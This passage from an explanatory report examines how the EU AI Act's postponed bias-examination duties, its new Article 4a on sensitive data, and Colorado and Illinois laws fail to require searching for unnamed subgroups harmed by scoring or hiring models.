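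That duty doesn't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect in July, postponed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the first of these dates are generally exempt until someone substantially modifies them. A lender that started selling version A in 2027 and left it alone could avoid the duty, unless the system was meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

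Even when it applies, the duty may not expose version A. It is mainly about data, and the bank's data could be flawless. The records would correctly show that half of R's residents repay. The model reverses their scores, and an auditor has to compare those scores with outcomes in each district to detect the reversal. A provider could reasonably do this as part of examining its test data, but the Act doesn't prescribe a measure, a set of subsets, a tolerance or a minimum size. Technical standards could fill this gap. The European Parliament and Council cite the standards' late arrival as one reason for the delay.

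The amendments also changed the rules on using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or religion, to look for bias. Previously, the Act gave only providers of high-risk systems permission to do this. A new Article 4a extends that permission to the companies that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The extension doesn't require them to look for bias. Anyone who relies on the permission must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also keep other parties from accessing the sensitive data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

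These conditions protect privacy but make some audits harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a bank from giving an independent auditor its records on ethnicity, and early deletion means that a repeat audit may have to collect the data again. Searching for multiaccuracy violations is easier under these rules than running group-level checks, because the search can often start without sensitive data. The decision tree that found R's misjudged residents used only addresses and scores. The auditor would need sensitive data later, to check whether the people harmed belonged to a protected group.

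### State laws and the missing search

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the most ambitious state law of its kind in the US. It gave companies a duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops that duty and starts on 1 January 2027. EPIC, a privacy organisation that regretted the change, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law also no longer requires companies using the AI systems covered by the Act to run risk management programmes.

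Since 1 January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and have banned discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban covers AI that has a discriminatory effect, so a worker doesn't need to prove intent, and it specifically forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected class. It could therefore apply to a hiring tool that singled out a district like R. But the amendments don't require an audit, so someone would have to notice the discrimination before the ban could be enforced.

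None of these laws requires anyone to search for a harmed subset that nobody has named. New York fixes the categories in advance, the EU leaves the method to the provider, and Illinois bans discriminatory results without requiring employers to look for them. An employer can search voluntarily, but a record of whom its tool has harmed could become evidence against it. In its advice on Local Law 144, DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps such findings confidential. Employers can then find and fix problems quietly, but the people already turned away cannot learn what happened.
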